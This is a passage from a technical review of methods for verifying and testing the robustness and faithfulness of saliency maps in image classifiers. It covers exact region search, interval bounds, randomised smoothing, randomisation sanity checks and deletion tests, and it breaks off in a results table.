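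The search takes place in Θ because pixel space can contain too many regions to search. A classifier with 100 neurons and 784 pixels falls under the formula's second case, which gives 2¹⁰⁰ regions. In Θ, n is 2, so the bound grows only with the square of N. Along a straight line, where n is 1, Hanin and Rolnick expected about as many regions as neurons, and the counts for MNIST networks with 96 neurons stayed close to that throughout training. Even when they replaced the labels with random ones, which forces a network to memorise, the count rose only slightly.

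Hanin and Rolnick's rule of thumb for a plane, half the square of the number of neurons, gives about 1.4 million regions for the smallest combined network, 6.5 million for the one with a 2,028-neuron classifier and 134 million for the largest. These figures are probably too high, partly because the rule counts regions in an infinite plane, whereas Θ is a bounded part of one. For brightness with a patch, the lines at which the perturbation neurons switch also have only two directions, one for pixels under the patch and one for all the others. Parallel lines never cross, so they create fewer regions than random lines would. With translation the directions vary more, because a pixel's weight on the shift depends on the difference between two pixel values. Hanin and Rolnick's theorem doesn't cover networks that share weights between neurons, such as convolutional networks. They expect similar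 results for convolutional networks but haven't verified the details.

A quadratic number of regions and quadratic work per region suggest that the running time of a full search grows with the fourth power of the network's size. Doubling the network would then multiply the running time by 16, and a computer a hundred times faster could handle a network only about three times as large. Munakata and colleagues note that their Python tool isn't fully parallel yet and that making it so should be fairly simple, but on this estimate the change would not bring the method much closer to handling real classifiers.

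The paper describes the increase in median running time as exponential, but the data are also consistent with a steep polynomial. At 2,028 neurons, more than half of the attention runs hit the two-hour limit, so the median there is just the limit. Depth and layer type also change with size, so it is hard to attribute the increase to the number of neurons alone. These uncertainties make little practical difference, because VGG-16 has more than 13 million ReLU neurons, several thousand times as many as the largest classifier on which the label search worked, and the paper states that the method isn't usable at that scale without approximation.

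Adding perturbations also takes much more computation. All the experiments vary two parameters. With three, the same rule gives N³/6 regions instead of N²/2, which is N/3 times as many. For the 800-neuron classifier with its perturbation layers, that is about 790 times as many regions. An engineer who wants to verify darkening, a patch and a shift together would therefore probably have to check them in pairs, which can miss an error that occurs only when all three are combined.

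### What the experiments leave open

The case for attention robustness depends on the claim that it reveals weaknesses that label robustness misses. The experiments measure whether the search finishes and what it finds, but they do not test that claim statistically. The only support for it is a set of illustrated examples. In one, the label edge shows that a faint patch combined with a moderate brightness change can cause an error, while the attention edge shows that brightness changes disturb the map more than the patch does. Munakata and colleagues conclude that any combination involving brightness carries more risk.

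In the 2022 version, Munakata and colleagues write that they have "demonstrated" that attention robustness captures such weaknesses more accurately. In the published version, they write more cautiously that they have "provided a few cases".

A proper test could use the existing method. For each image, it would record how much of a single perturbation the map and the label each tolerate, then add a second perturbation and check which tolerance better predicts an error. The comparison with the label is essential because a classifier already close to a label change will fail sooner under a second perturbation. With twenty images, the test could detect only a strong effect.

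The choice of images is a further limitation. MNIST and Fashion-MNIST show a single object on a plain black background, so a classifier has no snow, hospital marker or other background detail to rely on. The experiments can show that a map degrades as an image darkens, but not that the method detects a classifier whose response moves from the object to a misleading background, which is the danger that makes the property worth verifying. Testing this would require natural photographs, and even small colour images have more pixels and usually need larger networks.

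The 2022 version also lists max pooling as unsupported, though this is a limitation of the tool more than of the theory, since a few ReLUs can express the operation. Taking the largest of four values requires three comparisons, and so at least three extra neurons for each output of the pooling layer, which again adds computation. Both versions leave smoothed gradients and integrated gradients to future work. These methods combine gradients from many different images, so their maps need not be constant within an activation region, and checking one point is no longer enough to verify the whole region.

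### Replications and related work

No one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or directly extended the method. The 2022 and 2023 versions contain the same table of results, and a two-page version that Munakata and colleagues presented at the APSEC software engineering conference in 2022 has the same five authors. The tool is public, so others could rerun it, and the mismatch between the label search and the combined search would be a good place to start.

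In the closest later work, *Towards Robust Saliency Maps*, Le, Gurfinkel and colleagues (2025) verify a different property of the same kind of map. The property, which they call saliency-robustness, is that the network must classify any input that produces a certain gradient map in a certain way. They combine two existing verifiers, Marabou and CROWN, to prove or disprove it. In experiments on MNIST and a synthetic dataset, they found the gradient map "surprisingly effective" as a certificate of the predicted label.

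The three-pixel classifier from earlier satisfies attention robustness but not this requirement, since a patch on its third pixel changes the label without changing either map. Conversely, a classifier's maps can always determine the label but move to the wrong part of the picture as the light fades. The result of Le and colleagues is therefore encouraging for using gradient maps as evidence about a label, but it doesn't show that the maps stay on the right part of the picture.

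## Guarantees for networks too large for exact search

Exact search rarely finishes on saliency maps once a classifier has more than about 800 neurons, so any guarantee for larger networks requires a compromise. Interval methods prove a result for every image in a range, but their bounds on the gradient are loose. Randomised smoothing replaces the map with an average of the maps for many noisy copies of the image, because this average provably changes slowly as the image changes.

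### Passing intervals forwards and backwards

Wicker, Heo and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks*, compute limits on the gradient for a whole set of images at once. They start with a range for each pixel, for example 0.025 either side of its brightness. They go through the network layer by layer to find the lowest and highest values each neuron's sum could take. They then work backwards from the output to the pixels, as in an ordinary gradient computation, but with an interval in place of each number.

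The backward pass needs the derivative of each ReLU. This derivative is 1 if the neuron's sum is positive throughout the range and 0 if the sum is negative throughout. If the sum could have either sign, the derivative can only be safely bounded between 0 and 1.

The method passes intervals through a layer with weights W by writing each interval as a centre c and a half-width r. The new centre is Wc and the new half-width is |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. Because these values are never negative, uncertainties cannot cancel. Both passes together take about as much computation as four ordinary forward passes, however wide the range is.

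The result is a lower and an upper bound on each pixel's gradient, which is enough to check attention robustness. Suppose the expected map is (1, 1, 0), and the bounds are 0.8 to 1 for the first pixel, 1 to 1.2 for the second and 0 to 0.1 for the third. The actual map can then differ from the expected one by at most (0.2, 0.2, 0.1), an L2 distance of 0.3. If the sum of these maximum distances over all classes is at most δ, the property holds for every image in the set. Otherwise, the result is "unknown".

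### A neuron that might switch

The earlier classifier with score A = ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) + 0.2 shows a limitation of the interval method. The input's first pixel has brightness 0.8, so darkening it by up to 0.6 lowers the neuron's sum from 0.5 to as little as −0.1. The true gradient is 1 until β = 0.5 and 0 after that, so over the whole range the method can only bound the gradient between 0 and 1. With δ = 0.5, it can't certify anything, although the map is correct over five sixths of the range.

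Splitting the range in half certifies the first half, from β = 0 to 0.3, because the sum stays between 0.2 and 0.5 there and the derivative is exactly 1. The second half is still undecided, but splitting it again certifies the piece from 0.3 to 0.45. Each further split leaves one undecided piece containing β = 0.5, half as long as the one before.

The limits of 0 and 1 are accurate for one neuron, since both values occur, but with several neurons the limits can include values that never occur. For example, the score ReLU(u) − ReLU(−u) equals u, so its derivative is always 1. If u runs from −0.1 to 0.5, either neuron could be on or off, and the interval method returns a range of 0 to 2 for the derivative because it doesn't record that exactly one of the two is on at any time. A deep network has many dependencies like this, and each layer widens the intervals it receives from the previous one.

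### Training a network to be certifiable

Because of this looseness, the method certifies little for ordinary networks. On PneumoniaMNIST, a set of chest X-rays reduced to 28 by 28 pixels, a normally trained network's maps resisted attacks well, but Wicker and colleagues could not certify their robustness.

They therefore add a penalty to the training loss, proportional to the total width of the gradient intervals. This favours networks whose gradients provably vary little around each image. Accuracy fell by 3% on PneumoniaMNIST and 5% on images of skin conditions. On images of blood cells it fell by 20%, but the share of certified images rose from 0 to 73%.

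The certificates behind these percentages prove less than attention robustness. They guarantee only that no allowed change makes the map resemble a small square in a corner of the picture. For fully connected MNIST networks, Wicker and colleagues proved this for every possible image, which includes every amount of darkening. But a linear classifier, whose map is the same for all images, would also pass this test as long as that map doesn't look like a corner square.

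A second test on MNIST compares the length of the farthest map that the limits allow with the length of the original map. It accepts a ratio of up to 2.0, a threshold chosen by eye. If the original map is (0, 3, 1, 0) and the farthest allowed map is (3, 0, 0, 1), the ratio is 1, so a map could move to entirely different pixels and still pass. An engineer who wants attention robustness should keep the same limits but measure the distance to the expected map instead.

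The penalty also suits darkening better than translation. It reaches zero when the gradient is constant around an image, but when an object moves, the saliency map should move with it. The training range of 0.01 per pixel is too small to include a visible shift of a sharp object, but a larger range would make this conflict worse.

The same arithmetic can cover changes to the network's weights as well as to the pixels. On medical images, Wicker and colleagues obtained certificates that hold when every weight changes by up to 2.5%. Such a certificate could help when engineers round a network's weights to make it smaller, provided the rounding stays within that limit.

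### Splitting the parameter range

Wicker and colleagues let each pixel vary independently. Adding perturbation layers in front of the classifier doesn't restore the dependence between pixels, because the first interval step discards it.

Splitting is practical for a perturbation with a single parameter, such as darkening. Dividing a darkening range of 0.1 into 100 equal pieces leaves each pixel varying by only 0.0005 either side of the middle of its piece. That is a fiftieth of the 0.025 that Wicker and colleagues tested, and the computation takes about 400 forward passes in total. Splitting is infeasible when pixels vary independently, because halving the range of each of 784 pixels just once produces 2⁷⁸⁴ sets.

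Splitting the range wouldn't make the method work for VGG-16. Wicker and colleagues applied their method to convolutional networks with over half a million weights, but found that the approximation error in networks as complex as VGG-16 is too large for useful certificates. The method also doesn't cover pooling or batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales a network's intermediate values. Suppose a darkening range makes just 1% of VGG-16's 13 million neurons switch. Splitting it into a thousand pieces would still leave an average of 130 switching neurons in each piece, and loose forward limits would make many more appear to switch.

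### Averaging the map over noisy copies

In *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019) extended randomised smoothing, which doesn't analyse the network's layers, from labels to saliency maps. Maps need separate protection partly because training a classifier to keep its label under attack barely protects its map. When they attacked the maps of an MNIST classifier trained this way, an average of 58.5% of the most salient quarter of pixels stayed in that quarter, compared with 57.3% for a normally trained classifier.

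To smooth a saliency map, the program makes many noisy copies of the image by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel value. It computes a map for each copy, scales each map to lie between 0 and 1, and averages the maps pixel by pixel.

The guarantee comes from a limit on how much such averages can change. Let h̄(x) be the average at image x, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution, so that Φ(0.67) is about 0.75. If the image changes by an L2 distance d, then Φ⁻¹(h̄(x)) changes by at most d/σ. For example, if σ = 0.15 and a pixel's average is 0.75, an L2 change of 0.05 can lower the average to 0.63 at worst. The limit holds for any network because it depends only on the noise. Two bell curves whose centres are close together overlap almost entirely, so they give nearly the same average of any function with values between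 0 and 1.

Levine and colleagues use this to guarantee how many of the K most salient pixels stay among the top K. Suppose K = 10 and the 12th largest value is too far below the 8th to catch up. Then the 11th-ranked pixel is the only one outside the original top ten that can overtake any of the first eight, so at least eight of the original ten must remain.

In practice, the program estimates each average from a limited number of samples. The recommended number for SmoothGrad, the method that Levine and colleagues started from, is 50. For a standard ImageNet image, which has 150,528 values, 50 samples give a margin of error of 0.395 on a scale from 0 to 1, too large for a useful guarantee. With 8,192 samples, the margin falls to 0.031.

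Even then, the guarantees for averaged gradients were too weak to be of much use, probably because a few pixels have very large gradients, so scaling the largest to 1 leaves all the others close together near zero. Levine and colleagues solved this by setting the values in a chosen top fraction of each noisy map to 1 and the rest to 0. Each pixel's average is then the share of noisy copies in which it ranks in that fraction. This version gave useful guarantees on ImageNet for changes of up to 0.03 in the L2 norm.

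### Certifying each pixel

A guaranteed overlap is a single number for the whole image. If 80% of the top pixels stay, an engineer still doesn't know whether the 20% that may leave are scattered or make up the head of the dog. Anani and colleagues therefore certify each pixel separately. For a chosen K, they give pixel i one of three values:

- 1, if it is among the top K% of pixels with a probability above τ when noise is added
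- 0, if it is outside the top K% with a probability above τ
- no verdict otherwise

They set σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75. The verdicts hold for all changes of the image shorter than the radius

R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) = 0.15 × 0.674 ≈ 0.10.

This follows from the same fact about averages. A probability above 0.75 can't fall to 0.5 unless the image moves at least 0.10, so a pixel with the verdict 1 remains more likely than not to be in the top K%. (If an engineer repeats the procedure on the changed image, the probability may have dropped below 0.75, and the pixel may then get no verdict. It can't get the opposite one, apart from sampling error.)

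The procedure takes 100 noisy samples per image and accepts a 0.1% chance of error. At τ = 0.95, the share of certified pixels fell to zero for all methods because 100 samples are too few for that threshold. A pixel whose true probability of ranking in the top K% is exactly 0.95 will rank there in all 100 samples 0.6% of the time. This is above the 0.1% limit, so the procedure can't certify even a pixel that ranks in the top K% in every sample.

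Anani and colleagues compared twelve attribution methods on five ImageNet classifiers: three ResNets, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. For the transformer, they left out relevance propagation and one of the class activation map methods. They used 100 images that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence, so the maps are probably steadier than they would be on difficult images.

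For maps computed at the input pixels, RISE had the largest share of certified pixels, followed by layer-wise relevance propagation. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and the other backpropagation-based methods had almost no certified pixels. This is a problem for attention robustness at scale, because Munakata and colleagues define it using the plain gradient.

All the methods did better when Anani and colleagues computed coarse maps at the network's last spatial layer and enlarged them. However, a high share of certified pixels can be misleading. Plain gradients had some of the highest shares at that layer because they produced the same grid-like pattern for almost every input, and an unchanging pattern is easy to certify. To detect this, Anani and colleagues placed four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and measured how many of the pixels with verdict 1 fell on the image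 of the chosen class. Plain gradients at the last layer did no better than chance, while RISE and relevance propagation were close to perfect at the input when K was 10%. This test does not show whether the certified pixels drive the prediction.

RISE takes much more computation than relevance propagation. It computes each map from 6,000 randomly masked copies of the image, so 100 noisy samples require 600,000 forward passes per image. Relevance propagation needs one forward and one backward pass per sample.

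### What a radius of 0.10 covers

A radius of 0.10 is reasonable against an attacker who alters an image imperceptibly, the threat Anani and colleagues had in mind, but it is tiny for a change in lighting. If all 150,528 values of an ImageNet image change by the same amount b, the L2 norm of the change is 388b. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.10 therefore limits b to 0.00026. One step on the usual 256-level scale is 0.0039, so the certificate covers less than a tenth of one grey level.

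The paper doesn't state the scale of the pixel values. If the noise is added after the usual standardisation of ImageNet images, which stretches the values by a factor of about four, the figure is even smaller.

The radius allows slightly stronger changes when they are confined to a small area. For a square patch of 16 by 16 pixels, it allows a density of about 0.0037, which is still just under one grey level.

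More noise would increase the radius, but covering a uniform change of one grey level at τ = 0.75 would require a σ of about 2.3, more than twice the difference between black and white. No classifier could recognise anything in such an image. The share of certified pixels already fell for most methods when Anani and colleagues raised the radius to 0.17 and then to 0.22.

The certificate also applies to the averaged map, not the map of the clean image. At σ = 0.15, a typical noise pattern has an L2 norm of about 58, hundreds of times the certified radius. The certified pixels are therefore the ones that matter for classifying noisy versions of the photograph, but the deployed classifier receives the clean photograph.

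### Adding noise to the brightness instead of the pixels

Pixel noise mostly changes an image in ways unrelated to lighting. *TSS* (Li, Rimanic and colleagues, 2020) instead adds noise to the parameters of a semantic perturbation. For brightness, the program draws a random amount, adds it to every pixel, records the classifier's label, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier returns the most frequent label.

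The proof requires that two changes in a row amount to a single change of the same kind. Brightening by 0.1 and then by a random amount z is the same as brightening by 0.1 + z, so changing the image merely shifts the distribution of the noise. If the noise has standard deviation s, the label is safe for every brightness change b with

|b| < (s/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)),

where p₁ is a lower limit on the probability of the most frequent label and p₂ is an upper limit on that of the runner-up. With s = 0.15, p₁ = 0.75 and p₂ = 0.25, the right-hand side is 0.10, the same number as before. But it now measures brightness directly. It covers about 26 grey levels, 388 times as much as the same noise in the pixels.

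Clipping can break the condition. If darkening turns part of an image black, brightening it again doesn't restore what was there. Darkening by subtraction still meets the condition if the noise only darkens, since two successive darkenings add up even for pixels that reach zero. Li and colleagues use this kind of one-sided noise for blur, which can't be negative either.

They also certify blur, brightness, contrast and translation in combination, whereas Munakata and colleagues varied two parameters at a time. Such guarantees are needed because an attacker who tried random brightness changes of up to 40% cut an ImageNet classifier's accuracy from 74.4% to 21.8%.

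Rotation doesn't meet the condition. A program has to interpolate between pixels to rotate an image, so rotating it twice by 15° gives a slightly different result from rotating it once by 30°. For rotation, Li and colleagues go back to adding noise to the pixels. They certify the label at many sample angles and show that every angle in between produces an image within the certified radius of one of the samples. For 30.4% of ImageNet test images, they proved that the classifier gives the correct label under all rotations of up to 30° in either direction.

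### From labels to maps

Li and colleagues certify labels, and it is unclear whether anyone has published certificates of this kind for saliency maps. The mathematics carries over easily because "pixel i is in the top K%" is a yes-or-no output that can be treated as a label. The program can count how often it is true over random brightness levels. If the share is above 0.75 and s = 0.15, the majority verdict holds for every brightness change of up to 0.10. For translation, the program would have to shift each map back by the amount the image moved before counting. Plain gradients might do better than they did under pixel noise, since the classifier would receive realistic images instead of grainy ones, but this needs testing.

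Another option, adapted from Li and colleagues' procedure for rotation, makes the tiny radius of Anani and colleagues less of an obstacle. The darkened versions of an image form a line, and relatively few small balls can cover a short line. With a radius of 0.10, each certified map covers brightness changes of 0.00026 in both directions, so 192 maps are enough for a darkening range of 0.1. At 100 samples each, that is 19,200 gradient computations per image, which is feasible on a graphics processor. A pixel with the verdict 1 in all 192 maps would have a guarantee for the whole range. However, the chance of error rises from 0.1% for one map to as much as 19% for all of them, so each map would need a stricter test. A pixel would also lose the guarantee if it had no verdict in even one map.

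A more important weakness for safety is that smoothing over brightness can hide a failure in a narrow range, while attention robustness requires a valid map at every parameter value. Suppose a classifier's map collapses whenever the darkening is between 0.20 and 0.21. With s = 0.15, at most 2.7% of the random brightness levels fall in that band, so the smoothed map hardly changes and the certificate still holds. But a camera operating at that light level would give the classifier an image for which its map is wrong. Deploying the smoothed classifier instead of the original would bring the certificate closer to the system in use, but every prediction would then require many forward passes.

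For a small network that engineers can train themselves, intervals over a finely split parameter range are probably the best choice, because the result covers every value in the range. For a finished ImageNet classifier, only smoothing is practical, and its guarantee applies to an average.

| Method | Guarantee | Perturbation | Network size | Cost per image | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
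| Exact search | Exact verdict in every region visited | One or two parameters | About 800 neurons for maps | Up to hours | Runs out of time or memory |
| Gradient intervals | Proof for every image in the range | Independent pixel ranges, or parameter ranges after splitting | Over half a million weights, with special training | About four forward passes per piece | Returns "unknown" |
| Smoothing over pixels | 99.9% confidence, for the averaged map | Any change with an L2 norm below about 0.10 | ImageNet classifiers | 100 maps | Gives no verdict for many pixels; covers under a tenth of a grey level of uniform dimming |
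| Smoothing over parameters | Statistical, for the averaged output; shown for labels | Brightness, contrast, blur, translation | ImageNet classifiers | Many transformed copies | Can hide a failure in a narrow range |

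## Testing whether the saliency map shows what the network uses

These guarantees about the saliency map are of little use if the map doesn't show what the classification is based on. An edge detector, for example, marks the places where neighbouring pixels differ, without using the classifier. If an image darkens by subtraction, neighbouring pixels lose the same amount, so the edges stay the same until pixels reach black. If the image shifts, the edges shift with it. An edge map would therefore pass a test of attention robustness under both perturbations, no matter how bad the classifier is.

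The gradient does depend on the classifier. The open question is whether the gradient tells an engineer what the label depends on.

### Randomisation tests

Some popular attribution methods produce maps that look strikingly like the output of an edge detector, as Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They proposed two tests of whether a map depends on what the network has learned:

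- The parameter test replaces the trained weights with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down towards the pixels. If the map hardly changes, it can't reflect the training.
- The label test trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels, until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its maps should differ clearly from those of the properly trained network.

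The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed both tests, but guided backpropagation failed. It computes a gradient, discarding negative values at each ReLU on the backward pass, and its maps stayed the same no matter how many layers had random weights. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies those maps by Grad-CAM's, also failed.

Integrated gradients and the simpler product of gradient and pixel value gave mixed results. In one example, the outline of a bird was still visible after the weights in several blocks of an ImageNet network were randomized. The ranking of pixels by absolute value also stayed similar, but the signs became unrelated to the originals almost as soon as the top layers were random. Both methods multiply by the pixel value, so on MNIST, where the background is zero, they can only highlight the digit. The absolute-value filter that Munakata and colleagues allow would be a poor choice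 for these methods because it discards the signs, which responded most to the weights.

*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the result of the parameter test depends on the images, which weakens the case against the methods that failed it. Its experiments used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. One network learned to name the digit and another learned to name the shape. On these tasks, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation both highlighted the right object, and their maps looked different from those of a random network, so both methods passed. An ordinary MNIST image has only one thing to highlight, which may be why the maps of trained and untrained networks look so alike.

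This reply shows that the verdict on guided backpropagation was too harsh, but it also makes the plain gradient's pass less convincing. Because the test's result depends on the images used, it is little evidence about other kinds of images. A map can also depend on every weight in the network and still highlight the wrong pixels.

### Maps that change when the label does not

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2019) showed in *Interpretation of Neural Networks Is Fragile* that changes too small to see can drastically alter an attribution map without affecting the label, as Jiao and colleagues note. Levine and colleagues' attacks on MNIST maps had a similar effect.

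These maps correctly show that the gradient changed. The network does respond differently to the altered image, and attention robustness exists to detect this. However, a large change in the gradient can accompany a negligible change in the score. Suppose a score is x + r(x), where x is the brightness of one pixel and r is a zigzag that repeatedly climbs to 0.005 and falls back to 0, with a slope of 1 or −1. The gradient switches between 2 and 0 every time x changes by 0.005, which is little more than one grey level, but the score never differs from x by more than 0.005.

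For practical purposes, this network responds to the pixel at a steady rate of 1. Yet comparing the maps at two brightness levels could show that the pixel's influence has doubled or vanished. A ReLU network can represent this zigzag exactly, though it's unclear how much of the instability in real maps comes from such zigzags. Averaging the gradient over a wider range of brightness removes the zigzag but may hide a failure in a narrow range.

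Someone can also alter the network itself so that its saliency maps mislead while its performance stays the same. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) cites experiments by Heo and colleagues (2019) that did this. The risk matters most if a classifier's supplier also supplies the maps as evidence of the classifier's quality.

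### Adding the same function to every score

Srinivas and Fleuret give a mathematical reason why such alterations are possible. Take any function h of the image and add it to the score of every class:

new score of class j = f_j(x) + h(x)

The softmax probabilities depend only on differences between scores, and h cancels in every difference, so the new classifier gives the same probabilities as the old one for every possible image. But the gradient of each score is now ∇f_j + ∇h, and ∇h can be anything.

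The three-pixel classifier from earlier shows how this affects attention inconsistency. Its scores are ReLU(x₁ + x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₃), and the image is (1, 0.5, 0.1). Suppose we add h(x) = k·ReLU(0.3 − x₂) to both scores. At the original image, x₂ = 0.5, so h and its gradient are zero and the maps are still (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). Darkening by 0.3 lowers x₂ to 0.2, where h has slope −k in x₂, so the maps become (1, 1 − k, 0) and (1, −k, 1). Each map differs from its expected value by k, so the inconsistency is 2k.

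The inconsistency is 0 when k = 0, 2 when k = 1, and 20 when k = 10. If δ is 3.0, the classifier passes in the first two cases and fails in the last. The verdict therefore depends on k, even though all three versions give identical probabilities for every image.

Adding a common function h to every class score can also hide a real change. If h is the negative of the class 1 score, the new class 1 score is zero for every image, so its map is always blank and therefore perfectly consistent. Munakata and colleagues sum over all classes, which offers some protection because no single ∇h can cancel the changes in two classes' maps if darkening changes them in different ways.

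Adding the same function to every score can also defeat the other safeguards proposed earlier. In the husky photograph, the dog fills the first two pixels and the map (0, 0, 3, 1) lies entirely on the snow. Adding h(x) = 36x₁ to every score turns the map into (36, 0, 3, 1), with 90% of it on the dog, although the classifier relies on snow as much as before. The added gradient also makes the original maps much longer without affecting how they change when the image is darkened, so a threshold set as a fraction of their length becomes far easier to meet.

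### Using score differences

Computing the map from the difference between two scores removes this freedom. For classes c and k,

∇(f_c + h) − ∇(f_k + h) = ∇f_c − ∇f_k,

so h has no effect. The difference f_c − f_k equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities, which means that the probabilities alone determine its gradient. In the three-pixel example, the difference map is (1, 1, 0) − (1, 0, 1) = (0, 1, −1) for every k, before and after darkening.

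The difference map is also more informative. Brightening the first pixel raises both scores by the same amount, so it doesn't help decide between the classes. The difference map gives this pixel zero weight, while the plain map for class 1 gives it the same weight as the second pixel.

Attention inconsistency needs only a small change. If c is the label of the original image, the new measure is

Σ_{k≠c} dist( map_{c,k}(g(θ, x)), g̃(θ, map_{c,k}(x)) ),

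where map_{c,k} is the gradient of f_c − f_k. Any filter has to come after the subtraction, because taking absolute values first would stop h from cancelling. The exact search works as before, since the difference between two linear functions is linear and its gradient is constant in each activation region. Gradients of the softmax probabilities would also be immune to h, but they vary within a region, so checking one point would no longer be enough.

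The zigzag problem remains even for gradients of the training loss, which h does not affect. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that these gradients can differ greatly between networks with almost the same loss.

Every trained network ends up with some common component h, even if nobody adds one deliberately, because the usual training loss depends only on the probabilities and so does not determine h. Srinivas and Fleuret argue that ordinary gradient maps still look sensible because a class score also roughly measures how typical an image is of the class. The gradient then shows which pixel changes would make the image more typical.

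They tested this on CIFAR-100, a set of small colour images in 100 classes. When they trained networks so that this implicit measure matched real images more closely, the gradient maps became more structured and explained more. Making the match worse had the opposite effect. In the main version, the closer match reduced accuracy from 78.01% to 72.20%. If they are right, a sensible-looking map may show what the network has learned about how dogs generally look, rather than why it chose "dog" over "wolf" for this photograph.

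### Different methods, different verdicts

The attribution method also affects whether a map counts as consistent. Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues (2026), in *HiLRP*, extended layer-wise relevance propagation to newer vision transformers. They tested it on Swin-T, a transformer that processes an image in separate windows, by shifting images by multiples of the window size and comparing the maps using rank correlation. This is 1 if two maps rank the pixels in the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated. The correlation was about 0.90 for the relevance maps and 0.41 to 0.61 for a gradient map. If an engineer required 0.8, the same network would pass with relevance propagation but fail with the gradient method.

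The higher figure doesn't prove that the relevance maps are right, as the edge detector shows. Hiding parts of the image and recording how the score changes gives better evidence. Nishankar and colleagues did this with Shapley values, which measure the average effect of adding one image segment to a random selection of the others. The table gives the rank correlation between each method's map and the Shapley values, for 50 images and three transformers.

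| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.08 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.31 | 0.26 | 0.32 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Plain gradient | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.24 |

Each figure is uncertain by about 0.06. The plain gradient agrees only weakly with the measured effects on all three networks, which weakens the case for verifying it. HiLRP agrees better, though still moderately, and its own developers ran the comparison. The networks are also very different from the small ReLU classifiers on which exact search works. In the same benchmark, the highest point of the gradient map fell on the object for 82% of images with ResNet-50, a convolutional network, but for 54% to 65% with the two standard vision transformers.

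It's even possible to make saliency maps more consistent without changing the network. *DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) computes maps for 50 slightly rotated and noisy copies of an image, rotates the maps back and averages them. It also leaves out the part of the gradient that reflects changes in the network's internal weighting. Averaging over every angle of a full circle would make a map perfectly consistent under rotation for any network. Much of an averaged map's stability can therefore come from the averaging, even if the network relies on different parts of the image as it rotates.

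### Deletion and insertion

Consistency alone can't show which map is right, so researchers change the pixels a map highlights and measure the effect on the network's output. A deletion test removes pixels from the most to the least salient and records the probability of the predicted class as they are removed. If the map is faithful, the probability should drop quickly, so a small area under the probability curve is good. An insertion test starts from a blank or blurred image and restores pixels in the same order. The probability should then rise quickly, so a large area is good.

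Wróbel and colleagues removed the least salient pixels first, so a good map keeps the probability high. The averaged maps did better than the other methods on both transformers for which the paper shows curves, which is evidence for them beyond their consistency. A reader who doesn't check the order of removal could mistake that result for a failure.

Srinivas and Fleuret recommend recording probabilities or accuracy instead of raw scores, because a function added to every class score distorts the scores here too. In the three-pixel example with k = 10, blanking the second pixel lowers the probability of class 1 from 60% to 47.5% and changes the label. In a deletion test on scores, however, the pixel would appear to count against class 1, because the score of class 1 rises from 1.5 to 4. The score of class 2 rises more, from 1.1 to 4.1.

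A harder problem is that an image with regions removed is unlike any in the training data. The predicted probability may drop because the network was using those regions or because the altered image is unfamiliar, and the result depends on whether the regions are filled with black, grey or blurred pixels.

Some networks cause the opposite problem because their output hardly changes when parts of the image are masked. Nishankar and colleagues computed a widely used score, faithfulness correlation, for 118 combinations of network and attribution method. The averages lay between −0.07 and 0.09, while the typical spread between images was 0.23. The score couldn't distinguish good methods from bad ones, and Nishankar and colleagues attribute this to the networks' robustness to masking.

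Checking whether the saliency map lies on the object doesn't test whether the map shows what the network uses. Nishankar and colleagues found that a fixed blob in the middle of the picture, computed without using the image, did as well as real methods on one common localisation test and better than most on another. Photographers tend to put the object in the centre, so a central blob often overlaps it.

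### Training for consistent maps

If a network's saliency map moves when it shouldn't, training the network to keep the map stable may fix the map without changing what the network uses to classify the image.

Jiao and colleagues recognise this danger and avoid gradient maps in training. They divide an image into regions and add the most useful remaining region at each step until the selected regions alone give the predicted class a score of 0.7. They then train the network to select the corresponding regions after the image has been flipped or otherwise transformed. This method raised a vision transformer's stability score from 0.14 to 0.27. Two earlier methods, retrained with gradient-based maps, left the score at 0.14 and 0.13 and lowered accuracy by 1.7 and 1.0 points.

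The stability score is the overlap of the selected regions before and after a flip, divided by their combined area. If the combined area exceeds two thirds of the image, the score also shrinks in proportion to the uncovered area. The regions covered 55% of the image on average before training and about a third or less afterwards.

Suppose two regions each cover 55% of an image and share 40% of it. Their combined area is 70%, so the score is (40/70) × 0.30, or 0.17. Two regions of 31% that share only 13% have a combined area of 49% and a score of 13/49, or 0.27. The smaller regions score higher even though they overlap much less. Some of the reported improvement may therefore come from the regions becoming smaller, which is useful but doesn't mean they follow the object better.

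The average gains in accuracy on transformed images were small (0.55 and 0.33 points) and came mostly from scaling and warping. The result for translation was even weaker, as accuracy on shifted crops rose by 0.03 points for ResNet-50 and fell by 0.13 for ConvNeXt-B, another convolutional network.

A vision transformer benefited more on ObjectNet, a collection of objects in unusual poses and settings, where its accuracy rose from 36.1% to 40.9%. But a method that trains with gradient-based maps reached 39.1%, although such training had not improved stability in the other experiment. Consistency in the highlighted regions is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gain. The preprint still contains editing notes about results that need checking, so the smaller differences may be unreliable.

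Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) are more sceptical about what this kind of training achieves. In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, they trained a ResNet-50 on 3,064 brain scan images from 233 patients to distinguish three types of tumour. They compared ordinary training with a method that rewards Grad-CAM maps for staying consistent when images are cropped and flipped.

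| Measure | Ordinary training | Training for consistent maps |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 93.6% | 94.9% |
| Highest point of the map lies on the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
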